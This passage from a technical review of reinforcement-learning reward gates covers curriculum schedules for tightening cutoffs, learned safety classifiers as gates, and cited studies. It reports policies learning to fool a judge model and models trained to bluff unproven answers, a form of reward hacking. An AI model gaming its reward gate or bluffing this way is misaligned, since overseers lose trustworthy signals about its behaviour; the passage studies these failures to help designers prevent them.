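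A schedule that shrank the budget exponentially worked well when all tasks had the same final limit, but less consistently when each task had its own. The schedule also requires choosing its length in advance, which Tzannetos and colleagues estimated from how long CurlTraC had taken to converge.

Their theorem explains why tightening the limit in steps helps, using a tree in which a policy makes H left-or-right choices and only the leftmost of the 2^H endpoints meets the final limit. A random policy reaches that endpoint about once in 2^H tries and learns nothing before then. With gradual tightening, the left half of the endpoints earns reward under the first limit, so the policy learns to go left at the first choice. The left half of what remains earns reward under the next limit, and so on. The number of tries needed then grows roughly as H³. For 20 choices and a 10% chance of failure,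 their formula gives about 10,000 tries, while reaching the endpoint by luck takes about a million on average. The proof assumes that cost rises steadily from left to right, so passing a lax limit is always a step towards passing a strict one.

A reward rule can also be tightened before the policy is ready. *Vision-R1* (2026) trained models to locate objects in images, with the option of switching to a stricter reward rule partway through. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached a mean average precision (a standard detection score out of 100) of 26.6 with the original rule throughout, but only 23.3 when the rule was tightened halfway. The baseline was 17.7. The model struggled to keep its average precision and recall above 0.75, and it failed to meet the stricter standard after the switch. The switch helped a stronger model, Griffon-G-7B. A trigger based on performance would presumably have left Qwen2.5-VL-7B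 on the original rule.

### What carries over to a learned gating model

These gates use quantities a program can measure exactly, such as overlap with a labelled box or the number of tokens, so an output that clears a higher cutoff is better by construction. The arithmetic of flat groups depends only on the pass rate, so it applies to any 0/1 gate. But a learned classifier can give a bad output a high score, and a higher cutoff may still reward that output along with the good ones.

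In the four-group example, almost every output from the optimal policy at β = 0.25 and a cutoff of 0.5 passes the gate. Raising the cutoff to 0.8 lowers the pass rate to 33%, which leaves only about 4% of groups flat. Further training removes the borderline outputs, but it raises the shares of good outputs and confident misses in the same proportion, so the share of bad outputs that the gate can't detect triples.

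Performance triggers can also fail because a policy that learns to fool the gating model raises its pass rate. In the run where Wang's judge came to accept 91% of answers as accuracy fell, a trigger at 80%, the pass rate that Yang and colleagues first required, would have tightened the gate because of hacking, even though the policy wasn't ready. A designer who tightens a learned gate based on performance should therefore base the trigger on a measure outside the reward, such as human labels on a sample.

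### When the rule for tightening fails

The rule that decides when to tighten is itself a gate, and it can fail in the same ways. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) describes training a simulated humanoid robot to copy a leg lift. A rule increased the size of the lift whenever the robot's error, averaged over joints and time, was below 0.25 radians, with a minimum of about 42 training iterations between increases. The rule made seven increases, 41 to 44 iterations apart, so the error threshold never delayed one. Meanwhile, the lifting hip missed its target by 59 degrees, about 1 radian, and the robot kept both feet on the ground. The average error was only 0.06 to 0.07 radians because most joints hardly had to move and the miss lasted for only part of the motion.

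Bora notes that if a gate always passes or always refuses, its decision has zero entropy and so carries no information about the skill it should detect. Bora advises designers to log the number of refusals and to treat a schedule that has never refused as unvalidated.

Averaging over prompts can hide a failure in the same way. Suppose 90% of prompts are ordinary requests, and 99% of the responses to them pass. The other 10% are dangerous requests, and only 40% of the responses to those pass. The overall pass rate is 93%, so a rule that tightens the gate when that rate reaches 80% would do so even though most responses to dangerous requests already fail. Tracking a separate pass rate for each kind of prompt would avoid this.

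A threshold may also lie beyond what any policy can do. One of Bora's rules required the robot's foot to be in the air for 50% of the swing, but the reference motion reached only about 30% at half size, compared with 59% at full size. Bora's remedy is to run the reference through the gate at every planned level before training starts. The equivalent for a language model is to score responses that people have approved and count how many clear each planned cutoff. The evidence comes from one simulated robot, but the check is easy to run.

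The order of changes also matters. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) recommends starting with supervised fine-tuning, adding partial credit if the reward is stuck at zero, and gating on correctness only when the policy exploits a reward with several parts. By the arithmetic above, a correctness gate added before the policy gets any answers right would give every response zero reward, recreating the "cold start" that partial credit addresses. When the reward is zero, Verma first checks the variance within groups and the code that extracts answers. A designer should likewise rule out a parsing error before blaming the cutoff.

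### Loosening the cutoff

Niu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Action Reinforcement Learning for Quantum Architecture Search*, use a cutoff that can tighten or loosen. Their policy designs quantum circuits that estimate a molecule's lowest energy, and it earns a bonus of 5 when a circuit's energy falls below a threshold. The threshold drops slightly after a set number of successes, which tightens the gate. At regular intervals it resets to the best energy so far plus a small allowance. This usually tightens the gate further, but loosens it if the earlier steps lowered the threshold below that value.

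The reset keeps the threshold close to something the policy has already achieved, which deals with Bora's reachability problem. Niu and colleagues did not test their method without the moving threshold, so it's unclear how much that part helped. The method would be risky with a learned safety gate, because the best-scoring output so far could be one that the gate is confidently wrong about.

Loosening a flat gate may have little effect on a policy that already passes. Every output that cleared the stricter cutoff also clears the looser one, so nearly every group earns eight identical rewards and the gate gives no signal. Outputs that only the stricter cutoff blocked now earn the reward, but only if the policy samples them. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy under a flat gate makes a blocked output about 22,000 times rarer relative to passing ones. The KL penalty would pull such outputs back,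 but slowly if β is small. Lowering an overly strict cutoff therefore may not recover the acceptable responses it drove out.

A cutoff can also loosen by accident. Bora's robot reached a target speed of 1.7 metres per second in one stage but restarted at 1.0 in the next, because the checkpoint included the network's weights but not the difficulty level. The target then stayed at 1.0 for 2,000 iterations. Saving the cutoff with the model prevents this. Pass rates from before and after a cutoff change aren't comparable, so progress should be tracked at one fixed cutoff.

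### Does true behaviour survive the change?

No published study appears to have moved a learned safety gate's cutoff during training and tracked true harm. Cundy and Gleave used a separate run for each detector setting. Safe RLHF came closer by raising its offset between rounds, but that offset applied to an average, and other settings changed at the same time.

The closest evidence on tracked misconduct comes from Bottman and Oblomkov, who changed the reward for honest answers and used no cutoff. Their model decides whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. If it answers "underivable", it earns a reward of r only if an exact checker accepts its supporting work. If it answers "derivable" without a valid proof, it earns a smaller reward, b. On an underivable puzzle, that second answer is a bluff that always earns b. An honest attempt succeeds with probability p, so honesty earns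 more on average when p × r is greater than b.

In one experiment, the rewards were set so that p × r / b was 0.92 for a model with p = 0.66, which slightly favoured bluffing. In three runs trained with these rewards from the start, the share of honest answers on underivable puzzles fell from 94% to between 4% and 15%, then recovered to between 20% and 47% by the end. Three other runs started from a copy of the model that had already trained for 200 steps with a reward only for valid work. Under the same final rewards, these runs stayed at least 67% honest and ended at 78% to 82%. The first phase had raised p to 0.77, so honesty now earned more reward than bluffing. Without that phase, honest attempts became rare before the model had time to improve at them.

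The improvement depended partly on real checking. On easier puzzles, a model that trained under the checker with a generous reward stayed 89% to 99% honest after the reward was cut. When the generous phase instead rewarded honest answers at random, at the starting success rate, honesty fell to 29% after the cut before recovering to 83%. Each of these results comes from a single run. Too generous a reward also did harm. In a bug-finding version of the task, models trained at a p × r / b of 3 called about half of the correct programs buggy.

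These results support an easy first phase only when the checker is exact. A learned gate with a lax cutoff also rewards false passes, so its easy phase would train some of the behaviour that the designer later wants to remove. In Moya and colleagues' analysis, false passes also tend to become easier to reinforce as they become more common. Starting lax would help the policy learn what passes, but some of what it learns could lie above the final cutoff.

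### A fixed cutoff with a changed gating model

A gate with a fixed cutoff can still tighten or loosen when the gating model changes, because a score of 0.5 from one model may not mean the same thing as 0.5 from another. For example, Meta's auxiliary safety loss would have made a gate fixed at 0.5 catch many more unsafe responses, though it barely improved how well the safety model ranked responses. Replacing the gating model during training can therefore affect the policy as much as a large change in the cutoff, especially if the policy had learned to exploit a weakness in the old model.

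The cutoff therefore needs a fresh check after any such change, as Lee and colleagues advise for new versions of Jev. The check should use outputs from the current policy, since older samples may contain few of the responses it now writes. Suppose people label 1,000 current outputs and find 800 acceptable and 200 unacceptable. At its cutoff, the old gating model passes 760 of the acceptable ones and 60 of the unacceptable ones. The new model is more accurate, and the designer can choose its cutoff in two ways:

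| Choice for the new model | Acceptable outputs passed | Unacceptable outputs passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pass rate as before | 790 | 30 | 82% |
| Same number of false passes as before | 798 | 60 | 86% |

The numbers are invented, but designers do face this choice. Keeping the pass rate at 82% halves the false passes. Keeping the false passes at 60 lets eight more acceptable outputs through but gives up that safety gain. If the old cutoff came from Elkan's cost rule and the new scores are calibrated on the policy's outputs, the designer can keep the same cutoff, though the pass rate may still jump.
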